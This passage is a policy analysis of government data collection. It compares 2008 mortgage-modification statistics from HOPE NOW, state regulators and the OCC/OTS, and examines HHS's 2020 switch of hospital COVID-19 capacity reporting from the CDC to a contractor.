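The states' form collected narrower and more useful figures: the number of borrowers at least 60 days behind at the end of a month, which was the group's test of serious delinquency, and the number of those borrowers in any kind of loss mitigation. The State Foreclosure Prevention Working Group's second report, *Analysis of Subprime Mortgage Servicing Performance* (2008), came out in April and followed the same thirteen servicers through January.

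| | States | HOPE NOW, January estimate | HOPE NOW, February estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicers reporting | 13 | 9 | 14 |
| Coverage | About 58 percent of subprime loans | About 58 percent of subprime loans | About 62 percent of all mortgages |
| What it counted | Seriously delinquent borrowers in loss mitigation at month's end | Subprime repayment plans and modifications over six months | Prime and subprime repayment plans and modifications over six months |
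| Main result | 25 percent in January 2008 | 39 percent of delinquent subprime borrowers helped | 68 percent of delinquent subprime borrowers helped |

The group concluded that seven in ten seriously delinquent borrowers were not on track for any solution, though the share in its table is closer to three in four. Only 20 percent were in a process meant to let them keep the home, and another 3 percent were on course to give it up by selling it or handing it to the lender. These shares had hardly changed since October, although HOPE NOW had started its mailings since then. Servicers had 56 percent more modifications under way than in October but 17 percent fewer repayment plans. Overall, the number of borrowers in loss mitigation had grown only about as fast as the number of seriously delinquent borrowers.

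HOPE NOW's 68 percent and the states' 25 percent could both have been accurate. A borrower might have agreed to a repayment plan in August, missed the second payment and been four months behind by the end of January. HOPE NOW would have counted that plan as help given in the second half of 2007. The same borrower would have appeared on the states' form as seriously delinquent with no help under way. Officials deciding whether servicers could cope needed the states' measure.

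Data from the seven missing servicers would be very unlikely to have changed the finding. If serious delinquencies were spread among the 20 companies in proportion to their size, the seven would have needed about 90 percent of their seriously delinquent borrowers in loss mitigation for the overall share to reach half. The missing data mattered more for questions about individual companies. The group could see that the share of borrowers in loss mitigation had risen at five servicers and fallen at six, but Chase and Wells Fargo were not among those 11.

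The form also showed that many loans became delinquent before their rates reset. Among loans due to reset in the third quarter of 2009, 28.5 percent were already delinquent in January 2008, up from 21.4 percent in October 2007. Only about 3 percent of delinquent loans had become delinquent directly because of a first reset. The group blamed fraud and weak checks on borrowers when the loans were made.

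The main national plan at the time, which the American Securitization Forum (a trade association) had drawn up with servicers and investors, offered a five-year rate freeze to some borrowers who were up to date on their payments but could not afford the reset. It offered little to borrowers who had already fallen behind, whose cases servicers still had to handle one at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *The HOPE NOW Alliance/American Securitization Forum (ASF) Plan* noted that the available data did not separate the plan's modifications from others, which made it hard to tell how much the plan achieved.

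The states' figures also had weaknesses. Two of the thirteen servicers did not report cases in progress, so the central finding rests on data from eleven. After the first report came out, several servicers corrected their data because they had misread a definition or made a mistake. One correction greatly reduced the number of cases that had ended with the borrower simply catching up on payments. Because the group had only totals, it had to rely on servicers to find such errors.

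### Participation after the first report

In its first report, the State Foreclosure Prevention Working Group called on the OCC to encourage national banks to work voluntarily with the states. In April the group was still following the same thirteen servicers, and it put their share of the market at 57 percent. By then the OCC had ordered the large national banks to report to it, and the group asked the OCC to combine and publish the data. The group issued another report in September 2008. The states were still following thirteen servicers when the Congressional Oversight Panel reviewed the available data early the next year.

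## Requiring the data and fixing the definitions: the OCC's mortgage collection

The states could only ask servicers for figures, but the OCC could order the banks it supervised to hand over a record for every mortgage, and it did so on February 29, 2008. It published the first results in June. Most of the contrast between them and HOPE NOW's far larger totals came from a misreading, but the trade press concluded that somebody was badly wrong. The OCC later used the loan records to show, as HOPE NOW's surveys could not, that more than half of the borrowers whose loans servicers modified in early 2008 were behind again within six months.

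### Nine banks and a 30-day deadline

The OCC supervised about 1,700 national banks but sent its order to only nine. Dugan (2008), in *New Comprehensive OCC Report on Mortgage Performance*, explained that these nine did over 90 percent of national banks' mortgage servicing and serviced about 40 percent of the country's mortgages. They also had computer systems that could produce large amounts of data on request. Including the other 1,690 or so banks would have added very little coverage and many more submissions to check.

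Planning began in late 2007, according to *Testimony of Joseph H. Evers* (2009), an account to Congress by the official in charge of the collection. After the meeting with the banks on February 7, OCC staff sent them draft definitions and reporting schedules and asked for comments. The staff also showed the drafts to the HOPE NOW alliance, which expanded its subprime measures to bring them closer to the OCC's. The OCC changed some of its definitions to fit the alliance's. This took only three weeks and let the OCC find out what data the banks could supply before it issued an order.

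The OCC letter gave the banks until March 31 to send figures for each month from October 2007 through February 2008, on a "best efforts" basis. After that, each month's figures were due within 30 days of the end of the month. A bank that lacked some of the items still had to provide them as soon as it could, and OCC staff would call after the first submission to discuss its quality and the bank's plans for filling the gaps. Because the OCC asked for past months, its first report could cover half a year. The letter described the figures as "aggregate," but the OCC ended up with loan-level data on 23 million loans, with 64 items for each loan in each month, such as the credit score, interest rate, unpaid balance and payment history.

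Some of the data the OCC wanted did not exist in usable form. Mortgage modifications had been rare before the crisis, and Evers said the collection exposed gaps in the servicers' records of loss mitigation. To comply, the servicers had to improve their systems, which no data vendor could have made them do, and the improvements also gave them better data for their own decisions.

### Fixing what the words meant

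Even the large national banks used widely different credit scores to separate prime, Alt-A and subprime loans. The OCC therefore set aside the banks' labels and classified loans by the borrower's credit score when the loan was made, using its own cut-offs of 660 between prime and Alt-A and 620 between Alt-A and subprime. Dugan conceded that people might quibble with the numbers, but a loan would now be in the same class whichever bank serviced it.

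The drawback is that a credit score describes only the borrower. In *OCC Report vs. Hope Now*, a post on the finance blog Calculated Risk, Tanta (2008) pointed out that the OCC's classes ignored the loan-to-value ratio and whether the borrower had documented any income. A borrower with a score of 700 who had put nothing down and documented no income counted as prime. The OCC collected both facts separately, along with each servicer's own label, so its analysts could have sorted the loans differently, but anyone who had only the published totals could not.

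The definition of help mattered most for the dispute that followed. Some servicers had counted any conversation with a borrower about lower payments as loss mitigation in process, while others waited until a plan was in effect. The OCC counted a payment plan (its term for a repayment plan) or a modification only when the servicer and the borrower had agreed to it. Dugan called this definition conservative and said it would produce lower numbers. The first report also left out several other kinds of help, including some new federal programs and refinancing that forgave part of the debt.

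The OCC also had to define when a loan was past due. Under the Mortgage Bankers Association's convention, a loan is past due once a scheduled payment has gone unpaid for 30 days. Under the other common convention, named after the OTS, a loan is not past due until the borrower misses a second payment in a row. The OCC chose the Mortgage Bankers Association's convention, which generally counts more loans as past due.

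### Checking and publishing

A data vendor ran the banks' files through standard checks, and mortgage banking specialists then reviewed the results. Evers told Congress that data had to pass before entering the database and that some servicers had to resubmit a month's file. The OCC also compared the totals with banks' quarterly financial reports.

Corrections continued after publication. The agencies first reported 208,250 new plans and modifications for the first quarter of 2008, then revised the number to 209,751 three months later, a change of less than 1 percent. HOPE NOW made a larger revision to its survey figure for the same quarter, from 502,500 in April 2008 to 484,669 a year later.

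The OCC published its first report on June 11, 2008, 72 days after the end of the period it covered and a little over three months after the order. The OTS brought in five large savings institutions, and the first joint report followed on September 12. Later reports took longer, as the agencies asked for more items and had more to check. The report for the third quarter of 2008 came out 83 days after the quarter ended, and the fourth-quarter report took 93 days. Congress, the states and the public had to wait for these reports, but bank examiners did not, because the monthly files came straight to the OCC.

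### A million borrowers or 167,000?

According to American Banker's *Dugan Hits Loan-Mod Reports as Overstated* (2008), HOPE NOW claimed that servicers had modified loans for more than 1 million borrowers between October and March, while the OCC had found only 167,000 borrowers helped in the same period. HousingWire (2008) reported the same figures and quoted an unnamed analyst who said, "Either HOPE NOW is wrong, or the OCC is." The next day, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2008) cited the OCC's report as a reason to pass refinancing legislation.

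The original documents do not support either half of the comparison. HOPE NOW's running total had passed 1 million, but that count started in July 2007. For the six months in question, the quarterly table in HOPE NOW's *Industry Modified 134,000 Mortgages in March* (2009) adds up to 966,667 cases, of which fewer than a third were modifications and the rest were repayment plans.

The OCC's number was further from what the press took it to be. It counted the 166,879 plans and modifications in place at the end of March 2008. The same report listed new plans and modifications by month, and these totaled 254,240 from November through March. Many borrowers had evidently entered a plan and left it before the end of March, either by catching up or by falling behind. The OCC had no figure for new cases in October because it compared each month with the one before, and its data began in October. If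 October was like November, the nine banks started about 301,000 plans and modifications from October through March.

The figures also need adjusting for coverage, because they come from nine banks and HOPE NOW's estimate was for the whole industry. Dividing the press figure of 167,000 by the banks' 40 percent share of all mortgages gives about 418,000, and dividing it by their 25 percent share of subprime mortgages gives about 668,000. On either basis, HOPE NOW still seems to have overcounted heavily. But the corrected figure of 301,000, divided by the same shares, gives about 752,000 and 1.2 million, and HOPE NOW's total lies between the two.

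A better method is to scale subprime and other loans separately. The nine banks serviced about 2 million subprime loans, which implies 8 million nationwide. Their share of all other mortgages would then be about 42 percent.

| New plans and modifications, October 2007 to March 2008 | Nine banks (October estimated) | Scaled to the whole market | HOPE NOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime loans | 130,296 | 521,000 | 572,945 |
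| All other loans | 170,394 | 402,000 | 393,722 |
| Total | 300,690 | 923,000 | 966,667 |

The two totals are within 5 percent of each other, though some of that agreement is probably luck. The OCC warned against extrapolating from its nine banks, and the "other" row includes loans with no credit score, some of which were subprime. HOPE NOW's figures match the joint data less closely. In the first quarter of 2008 the fourteen banks and savings institutions, with a little over 60 percent of all mortgages, started 209,751 plans and modifications. Scaling that up by their share of mortgages gives at most 350,000 for the industry, compared with HOPE NOW's 484,669. For HOPE NOW's figure to be right, the remaining servicers would have had to help borrowers at about twice the rate per loan. That is possible, because they handled more than their share of subprime loans, and subprime borrowers needed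 help more often.

Different definitions may therefore explain anywhere from almost none to a quarter of HOPE NOW's total, which is too little to account for a sixfold gap. Nobody could narrow that range much further, because HOPE NOW had collected only totals from its members and could not check which individual loans a stricter definition would exclude.

HOPE NOW's reply was mostly right. Schwartz said in a statement that the OCC's data covered nine banks and the alliance's covered many more servicers, so the two would "not match exactly." Dugan had said in the June 11 speech that "virtually none" of the industry's data had gone through rigorous checks. The next day he told the Washington Post, in an interview that Tanta quotes, that he had not meant to criticize the trade groups, whose figures "get you in the ballpark." By July 2 he was attributing the gap to "differences in the populations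 of underlying loans and in some key definitions."

The OCC printed the snapshot and the running count on facing pages under similar headings, and reporters used the wrong one. An agency that publishes both figures should put them side by side and say which one to use for the question people are asking.

### What became of the modified loans

HOPE NOW's count may have been roughly right, but it could not support the claim that people had kept their homes. The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, complained that the alliance did not report what kinds of modifications servicers were making or how the loans performed afterwards. A survey that asks each company for a monthly total cannot provide this information. Tracking performance requires checking the same loans again three or six months later.

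The OCC's data dictionary required each loan to keep one identifying number from month to month. In the third quarter of 2008 the agencies also asked servicers to track the loans they had modified earlier in the year. Dugan (2008) previewed the results on December 8 in *Remarks by John C. Dugan* and called them "somewhat surprising, and not in a good way." The preliminary re-default rate was nearly 53 percent after six months. Two weeks later the OCC and OTS published the final figure, which was two percentage points higher.

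| Loans modified in the first quarter of 2008 | Re-default after three months | Re-default after six months |
|---|---|---|
| All, at least 30 days late | 37.4 percent | 55.1 percent |
| All, at least 60 days late | 19.2 percent | 36.9 percent |
| Prime (30 days) | 23.7 percent | 38.5 percent |
| Alt-A (30 days) | 36.3 percent | 53.2 percent |
| Subprime (30 days) | 42.9 percent | 61.3 percent |
| No credit score (30 days) | 44.1 percent | 61.0 percent |
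| Owned by the servicer (30 days) | 35.1 percent | 50.9 percent |
| Owned by private investors (30 days) | 42.3 percent | 60.8 percent |

These rates include loans already in foreclosure. A borrower who is 30 days late has missed one payment and may well catch up, so the 60-day rate is probably the better guide to who would lose a home. That rate was still rising, and reached 43 percent after eight months. Loans that servicers modified in the second quarter did slightly worse after three months than those modified in the first.

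The agencies suggested that servicers had more freedom to offer lasting changes on loans they owned. Evers added that these loans might have been sounder to begin with, or the bank might have known the borrower better. The published table cannot separate these explanations because it does not split each owner's loans by credit class.

The first dictionary was poorly designed for answering the larger question of whether the modifications had made the loans affordable. It had a single item for the type of modification, with separate codes for a lower interest rate, a longer term, and the addition of missed payments to the balance, plus a "combination" code for any mixture. If a servicer added $9,000 of missed payments to a borrower's debt and cut the interest rate by half a point, the monthly payment might have gone up or down, but the servicer would have reported only "combination."

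In January 2009 the agencies replaced that item with separate yes-or-no items for a reduced rate, a frozen rate, a longer term, deferred principal, forgiven principal and missed payments added to the balance. The new dictionary, *OCC/OTS Mortgage Metrics* (OCC and OTS 2009), also requires the monthly payment before and after the change. The number of items rose to 99. OCC and OTS (2009) said that servicers would have to alter their systems to supply many of them and that the collection now required up to 2.38 billion pieces of information a month.

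The agencies planned to sort modifications by whether the payment had risen, stayed the same, fallen by up to 10 percent or fallen by more, and to report a re-default rate for each group. Evers expected the first such table in March 2009, more than a year after the original order. If the OCC had asked for the two payment amounts at the start, then in December 2008 the heads of the OCC and OTS could have settled much of their argument over whether modifications worked.

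### Why the states' rate was half as high

State officials doubted the 55 percent figure, or at least doubted that it represented modifications in general. Twelve attorneys general and three state banking regulators wrote to the heads of the OCC and OTS that the report was misleading and could discourage Congress from promoting modifications. *States Urge OCC and OTS to Push for Affordable Mortgage Modifications*, an MPA article, reproduces much of the letter. The states' own figures, from thirteen nonbank subprime servicers, showed a re-default rate of 25.8 percent for the same period.

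Some of the gap may come from different definitions of serious delinquency. In their earlier reports, the states had counted borrowers as seriously delinquent at 60 days. If they did the same here, the comparable federal figure is 36.9 percent, and the gap shrinks from 29 percentage points to 11. The states wrote that the difference was substantial even after adjusting for how each side reported.

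Riskier borrowers cannot explain the rest, because the states' servicers specialized in subprime loans, and at the federal institutions subprime loans had the highest re-default rate of any scored class. The states' explanation was that subprime specialists had learned to cut payments and principal more deeply, while banks and savings institutions still used methods designed for prime borrowers in a rising market. The states also noted that many modifications had increased the monthly payment. Their explanation is plausible, and Evers himself acknowledged that early modifications might not have produced affordable payments. But the states had only totals from their thirteen servicers, and the OCC had discouraged national banks from responding to the states, so neither side could run the other's test on its own loans.

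The states asked for a joint report. In February 2009 the agencies gave them the data dictionary, so the states could at least collect figures using the same definitions.

### Loans without scores and loans outside the pool

About 20 percent of the loans in the first report had no credit score. Banks had acquired many of them in portfolios bought from other companies, along with databases that the banks' own systems could not easily read. The OCC put these 4.6 million loans in a class called "other." By the third quarter, the share without scores had fallen to 14 percent. The missing scores had a disproportionate effect on the re-default results, because modified loans without a score re-defaulted about as often as modified subprime loans.

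The pool of loans was also safer than the market. The nine banks serviced relatively few subprime loans, and 66 percent of their prime loans were of the standard kind sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, compared with 43 percent across the industry. In June 2008 Dugan called the portfolio's quality "relatively satisfactory and relatively stable," with 2.2 percent of loans seriously delinquent at the end of March. Once the five savings institutions joined, the figure for the same date was 2.7 percent. Allowing for some restatement between the two reports, that implies a rate of about 3.6 percent at the five, which included Countrywide, IndyMac and Washington Mutual. An official who had only the first report would have thought the market healthier than it was. Even the combined data left out the servicers that neither agency supervised.

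The collection covered first mortgages only. In its February letter, the OCC promised a separate collection on home equity loans, with monthly reporting to begin on June 30, 2008.

### The company that ran the database

The OCC wrote that it used a data vendor "to aggregate, validate, store, and generate reports" but kept ownership and control of the data. Its reports did not name the vendor, but McDash Analytics of Denver appears on the cover of the January 2009 data dictionary, which is consistent with the Congressional Oversight Panel's account.

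By April, the cover of OCC and OTS's *OCC/OTS Mortgage Metrics Loan-Level Data Collection* (2009) carried a new name, LPS Applied Analytics, part of the group that had taken over McDash. According to its introduction, the document describes how the company would "help each contributor create data in this format." The vendor therefore not only stored files but also knew how each bank's internal codes translated into the OCC's items, and it ran the checks that determined whether a file was good enough.

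Because the OCC owned the data, the vendor could not lawfully withhold the records or sell them as its own, and the reports continued without interruption when the vendor changed owners. Replacing the vendor would still have been difficult. A new contractor would have needed the validation rules and a new translation for each of fourteen servicers, and owning the loan records does not automatically provide either. An agency that hires a company for this work should ask for both in the contract.

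### From loan records to quarterly totals

The Mortgage Metrics Report for the fourth quarter of 2008 covered about two-thirds of all mortgages. The original order to report the data had relied on the OCC's general power over its banks, but the Helping Families Save Their Homes Act of 2009 gave the reporting a basis in statute. The series continued after the crisis and after Congress abolished the OTS, and the OCC website still lists it among its publications.

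The data behind it became less detailed. Banks submit quarterly totals under a specification from the OCC (2016), which includes a table matching each total to items in the old loan-level collection. With only quarterly totals, the agencies could not have added a re-default rate in 2008 by following loans they already had on file.

Loan-level reporting continued in the Federal Reserve's stress-test collection. In the instructions for its *FR Y-14M Domestic First Lien Closed-End 1-4 Family Residential* form, the Federal Reserve told any bank already reporting to the OCC to use the same loan numbers in both collections, so that the agencies could match their records loan by loan.

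## Hiring a company to run the collection: hospital capacity in 2020

The vendor that the OCC hired in 2008 ran a new database of records that no federal agency was already collecting. But when HHS hired a company to gather hospital capacity data in April 2020, the CDC was already gathering much of the same data. The two collections ran side by side for three months. HHS then closed the CDC's with a few days' notice during a surge in cases, and for several weeks the federal figures were too unreliable to use on their own. They became more reliable over the next half year, probably more because of Medicare's payment rules and clearer instructions than because of the contractor.

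### Two channels for the same figures

Hospitals had reported infections to the CDC through its National Healthcare Safety Network for 15 years. The CDC added a COVID-19 module on March 27, 2020, and two days later Vice President Mike Pence asked every hospital to use it. Within weeks, more than 60 percent were reporting daily, according to a letter from Senator Patty Murray on the Senate HELP Committee's website (2020).

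HHS launched HHS Protect on April 10 to combine COVID-19 data from more than 200 sources. GAO lists five ways hospitals could now report. They could stay with the CDC's network or use a new web portal from TeleTracking Technologies, a Pittsburgh company that makes software for managing hospital patients and beds. They could also let their state or state hospital association report for them, authorize their software supplier to share the data, or post the figures on their own websites, though no hospital was using that last option by June 2021.

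TeleTracking ran the portal where hospital staff entered their numbers. Palantir, a large data company, supplied software for HHS Protect, where officials viewed those numbers alongside data from the states and the CDC.

### What HHS bought

On April 10, HHS signed a six-month, $10.2 million contract with TeleTracking. The procurement record, in ProPublica's *COVID-19 Rapid Deployment Plan for Real-Time Healthcare System Capacity Reporting*, gives the effective date as March 27, the day the CDC opened its own module. If that date is right, HHS was already arranging another reporting channel when Pence asked hospitals to use the CDC's module.

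Public accounts of the award contradict each other. The notice in GovForum's *HHS ASPR awards COVID-19 Rapid Deployment Plan for Real-Time Healthcare System Capacity* (2020) lists one bidder. A federal database at first described the contract as sole-source, meaning HHS had considered only one company. On July 17, the day a House subcommittee wrote to HHS about the contract, the entry changed to "full and open competition," according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Select Subcommittee Investigates Coronavirus Data Collection Contract* (2020). The Select Subcommittee also noted that the contract was nearly twenty times larger than the company's earlier federal contracts combined.

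HHS blamed a coding error and said that six companies had bid. An NPR investigation, WNYC's *Irregularities in COVID Reporting Contract Award Process Raises New Questions* (2020), found that HHS had used a broad agency announcement, an open call that agencies normally use for research ideas, which it had issued in August 2019, before the pandemic. NPR contacted more than 20 of TeleTracking's competitors and found none that had bid. The two counts of bidders could both be correct if six companies answered the general call but only TeleTracking proposed this system. However, HHS would not name the others or release its evaluations. NPR also described links between TeleTracking's chief executive and a firm that had arranged finance for the Trump Organization, but found no evidence that these links had influenced the award.

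A spokesperson for the chief executive told NPR that HHS had phoned the company because the department knew of its work on hurricane preparedness. This is a reasonable way to find a supplier in an emergency, provided the agency then says openly that it did not hold a normal competition. FedScoop reported that HHS did so for two Palantir contracts, citing "unusual and compelling urgency."

The table draws on procurement records that ProPublica republished and a list of relief spending from the research group Good Jobs First. G2Xchange Health's *HHS ASPR awards $22M Real-Time Healthcare Systems Capacity Tracking contract* (2022) announced the last award without naming the company, but GovForum filed the notice under TeleTracking.

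| Signed or announced | Company | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 10, 2020 | TeleTracking | $10.2 million | Six months of hospital data |
| April 10, 2020 | Palantir | $17.4 million | Software licenses |
| April 21, 2020 | Palantir | $7.5 million | Platform services for HHS Protect |
| September 28, 2020 | TeleTracking | $10.2 million | Six more months |
| March 31, 2021 | TeleTracking | $13 million | April to September 2021 |
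| January 2022 | TeleTracking | $22 million | One year |

TeleTracking's contracts come to about $55 million. The true total is probably higher, because none of these awards covers the last three months of 2021.

Outsiders learned little about the terms. When Murray and Senator Chuck Schumer asked about the contract, a lawyer for TeleTracking replied on August 3, 2020, that a "broad Non-Disclosure Agreement" covered information that was not already public. Talking Points Memo's *TeleTracking Claims NDA On Trump Admin Contract, Baffling Senators And Experts* quotes Charles Tiefer, a former acting general counsel of the House, as saying he had never seen a contract that expressly required a company to withhold information from Congress. American Oversight (2020), a watchdog group, then filed a public records request with HHS, partly to learn what the agreement contained.

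The HHS Office of Inspector General's *HHS Did Not Ensure Foundational Cybersecurity Controls Were in Place* (2023) gives the clearest description of what HHS paid for. The contract gave HHS "access to and use of" hospital data that TeleTracking collected through its portal. HHS was therefore buying a service, whereas the OCC had hired its vendor to run a database that the OCC owned.

HHS also skipped security checks to get both systems running quickly. HHS Protect started without a risk assessment, a security plan or a plan for recovering from a failure. HHS gave it temporary approval four days later, renewed that approval twice, and did not produce the risk assessment and recovery plan until September 2021. HHS also began using TeleTracking's cloud service without the security review its own policy required. It reported no major incident in either system during the audit. Officials said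 in the summer of 2020 that HHS Protect contained no personally identifiable information, but a privacy assessment that September found that it did.

### Why HHS closed the CDC's channel

The most specific reason concerned remdesivir, an antiviral drug that the federal government was rationing. HHS wanted to know how much each hospital had. According to GAO, the White House Coronavirus Task Force told the CDC to add the new fields within four days, and CDC officials answered that they needed longer to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act. That law generally bars a federal agency from collecting information from more than ten members of the public until it takes certain steps, such as asking for comments on the burden.

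HHS officials told the inspector general that with TeleTracking they could create new data fields quickly and collect data nationwide within three days. But hiring a company does not by itself exempt a collection from the Paperwork Reduction Act. HHS began asking for comments on its own hospital collection in September, two months after the switch. Some of the extra speed therefore came from collecting the data before inviting comments, and it is not clear why HHS could not have arranged for the CDC to do the same.

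Deborah Birx, who coordinated the task force, wanted every hospital to report all of its data every day. Science's *The Inside Story of How Trump’s COVID-19 Coordinator Undermined the World’s Top* (2020) reports that CDC staff thought this was impossible in a pandemic, and unnecessary because they could estimate missing values from partial data. Such estimates work well for a state's overall bed occupancy but are much less useful for finding out which hospital has run out of gowns. Birx therefore had a point about supplies, though she gave up on daily reporting of them in late September.

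Officials also called the CDC's figures incomplete but disagreed about the extent. Jose Arrieta, the HHS chief information officer, said in remarks that the CDC published on July 15 that the CDC's network regularly received data from 3,000 of about 6,200 hospitals (48 percent). HHS guidance from five days earlier had put the share at 85 percent, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2020). One count may have included hospitals that reported only occasionally. Arrieta added that TeleTracking had brought in 1,100 hospitals and that about 2,000 were reporting directly to HHS Protect. If no hospital used more than one route, the three together covered about 6,100 hospitals, nearly all of them, and about half of those reported through the CDC's network, which HHS was about to close to them.

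The CDC's director, Robert Redfield, gave two accounts of the decision. On July 15 he said the CDC had agreed to it. On July 31 he testified to Congress that the CDC had not taken part and that he had learned of the change afterwards.

In a memo dated Friday, July 10, HHS told hospitals to stop using the CDC's network by the following Wednesday. An official at the Texas Hospital Association told NPR that the number of items hospitals had to report rose from about 70 to 129. Staff still had to type them in by hand. HHS also told hospitals that their supply of remdesivir would depend on compliance, according to Michigan Public (2020).

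### Stale estimates and mismatched counts

The CDC took its hospital capacity figures off its website on July 15 and restored them the next day on HHS's orders, ProPublica (2020) reported. The restored figures were already out of date because the network was no longer receiving the data. HHS first promised to update its replacement site several times a day, and later daily. On July 30 the site's estimates of occupied beds still dated from July 21 to 23, according to WHYY's *COVID-19 hospital data system that bypasses CDC plagued by delays, inaccuracies*. HHS then said it would update the estimates weekly, whereas the CDC had updated its own three times a week.

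HHS posted a daily file of totals from the hospitals that had reported, but the totals often differed from the states' own counts. The comparisons below come from WHYY, Talking Points Memo and a second ProPublica article. The national count in the last column is from the COVID Tracking Project, a group at *The Atlantic* that compiled figures from every state.

| Late July 2020 | Federal figure | State figure |
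|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 patients in hospital, New York | About 1,800 | Fewer than 600 |
| COVID-19 patients in hospital, Louisiana | Fewer than 700 | More than 1,500 |
| COVID-19 patients in hospital, Colorado | 491 | 341 |
| COVID-19 patients in hospital, United States | More than 70,000 | More than 56,000 |
| Inpatient beds in use, Rhode Island | 118 percent | 78 percent |

The federal count included suspected cases, which could explain part of the excess in New York but not the shortfall in Louisiana.

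Errors of this size could have affected patients, because HHS eventually divided remdesivir among the states by each state's share of the country's confirmed and suspected COVID-19 patients. Under that rule, the federal figures for July 31 would have given New York about 2.6 percent of the supply and Louisiana 1 percent. With the state figures, New York would have received about 1.1 percent and Louisiana 2.7 percent.

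Some states lost reliable data on their own hospitals. NASHP's *States Raise Concerns about Moving Critical COVID-19 Reporting Data* explained that state and local health departments had been able to draw their hospital data directly from the CDC's network. Missouri's hospital association had built the state's public dashboard from the data that hospitals sent to the CDC. It took the dashboard down for twelve days because it could not trust the new numbers. Texas, then at a peak in hospitalizations, warned readers that its figures were incomplete. Arrieta had said that all 50 states had access to HHS Protect, but the system could not give them data from hospitals that had not yet worked out how to report.

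A spokesman for the Missouri association told ProPublica that big technology projects usually come with training, and sometimes with a period when the old and new systems run together. Both systems had been running since April. HHS could have required the new fields through TeleTracking and left everything else with the CDC until the two sets of figures agreed.

### What counts as a bed

Many of the errors came from unclear definitions. Officials from one hospital association and one state told GAO that HHS Protect had no data dictionary when it launched in April. In one state, 80 percent of hospitals' questions about reporting capacity concerned definitions, such as what counted as an intensive care bed. That was hard to say in 2020 because hospitals were turning ordinary beds into intensive care beds as the hospitals filled up.

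South Carolina's health department complained that hospitals had to report all available beds as one total on the TeleTracking form. That total might include psychiatric beds and newborn bassinets, which could not take an adult with COVID-19. Talking Points Memo's *HHS’ Last-Minute Order To Hospitals On COVID Data Created Weeks Of Chaos* describes a conference call on July 15 in which a manager at a children's hospital in Kansas City asked what counted as an adult patient, since the hospital was caring for people in their late 20s. HHS later defined adult patients as those in adult beds, so the form still missed adults in children's beds.

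The list of hospitals also had errors. HHS had included about six Missouri hospitals that had closed, which lowered the state's response rate because they sent no data.

The OCC had made banks pass its checks before their data entered the database, but HHS told *Science* that it had deliberately let incorrect data into its system and then tried to fix it. According to CDC documents that *Science* obtained, the data included negative numbers of occupied beds and a California hospital listed with more than 15,000 beds. In nearly 1,500 cases, a hospital was listed with more occupied beds than total beds.

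CDC staff had compared the CDC's network with TeleTracking in May, while hospitals were using both. For items such as beds occupied by COVID-19 patients, 3 to 6 percent of the values were missing in the CDC's network and 36 to 57 percent in TeleTracking's. By September 23, after the switch, most of TeleTracking's missing-data rates had barely changed, and only about 24 percent of hospitals were supplying every item. HHS disputed the September analysis without giving details. The May comparison is good evidence even though the CDC had an interest in making its rival look bad, because staff prepared it for Birx's team as well as their own agency, two months before the switch.

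### The payment rule and the recovery

On September 2, 2020, CMS made reporting a condition of participating in Medicare and Medicaid. Few hospitals could survive without that money. In October, Birx and the head of CMS announced that hospitals that still failed to report after warnings would lose it. The Federation of American Hospitals called this "sledgehammer enforcement." The head of the Missouri association objected that HHS had never clearly explained what it wanted and was sending hospitals inaccurate feedback on their reporting, according to Healthcare IT News' *HHS renews contract with TeleTracking, despite lingering questions*.

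HHS officials told GAO that the share of hospitals reporting rose after the rule and had passed 80 percent by November. By June 2, 2021, at least 95 percent of hospitals were reporting some capacity data in every state except Colorado (93.4 percent) and Alaska (87.5 percent).

These figures do not measure the effect of the rule, because the meaning of "reporting" kept changing. HHS claimed that 93 percent of hospitals reported during a week in late July, before the rule existed. That figure left out psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals and counted any hospital that had reported at least once that week. On October 6, Birx claimed that 98 percent of hospitals were reporting weekly and 86 percent daily. *Science* found that a hospital counted as compliant if it had reported a single item in the past week. The rule may have done more to make hospitals report often and fully than to bring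 in new ones.

The contractor probably deserves less of the credit. The 2021 percentages include hospitals that reported by any route, and by April of that year 32 states had approval to report on their hospitals' behalf. Nursing homes provide a rough comparison. In May 2020, CMS ordered them to report to the CDC's network, and by its own count about 80 percent had done so before the end of the month, without a new contractor.

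HHS had meanwhile made reporting easier. It asked for supply figures weekly instead of daily, gave hospitals more notice of changes, and held monthly webinars, some of which covered what counted as an intensive care bed. TeleTracking's main contribution was flexibility. For example, over the winter HHS added questions about influenza, new antibody treatments, and vaccinations of patients and staff.

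The data became widespread before they became accurate. In November a CDC analysis found that HHS Protect differed from the states' own data by more than 20 percent in 30 states, according to Healthcare IT News' *CDC analysis raises questions about HHS COVID-19 patient data tracking system*. SEJ's *Federal System For Tracking Covid-19 Hospital Beds Gives Poor Data* reports that, for November 16, HHS Protect showed 71 percent of Wisconsin's hospital beds as full, while another federal system showed 91 percent. The first figure implied about three times as many free beds as the second.

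The COVID Tracking Project warned against relying on the federal data in July, but by December it found HHS's national totals comparable to its own. Such totals can agree even when the figures for individual states are badly wrong, because the errors can cancel out, as those for New York and Louisiana partly did in July. But in *America's Most Reliable Pandemic Data Are Now at Risk*, published in January 2021, the group judged HHS's hospital data the best available to the public and warned against abandoning the new system.

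In December HHS had also begun publishing weekly figures for individual hospitals, going back to August 1, with a data dictionary. HHS argued in its announcement, *COVID-19 is complex as is COVID-19 open data*, that publishing the data would help improve them. Members of the public had already pointed out errors in one state's bed figures, which HHS then corrected.

CDC officials had warned that tying payment to reporting would tempt hospitals to make up numbers. The agreement between HHS's totals and the states' is only partly reassuring, because the same hospitals supplied the data for both.

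### What 2,600 shortages were worth

From October 2020, teams from several agencies searched the data for hospitals short of beds, staff or protective equipment. By June 2021 they had flagged about 2,600 shortages. States resolved about 1,500 of these after an alert, and about 100 needed federal help such as medical teams or supplies. Officials confirmed the information on the other 1,000 or so, which required no action.

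On these figures, nearly two in three flags led to some action, a good rate for a screening system. But hospitals and states might have found and fixed many of the 1,500 shortages without the data. An official in one state told GAO that the shortages were over by the time HHS called. Officials in another state said the system could show false shortages because it did not count supplies shared by hospitals in the same group. Nobody has published how many real shortages the data missed.

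The 100 or so cases that needed federal help are the best evidence of the system's value, because the federal government had to choose where to send a limited number of medical teams. HHS could not have determined from one state's data whether another state needed a team more.

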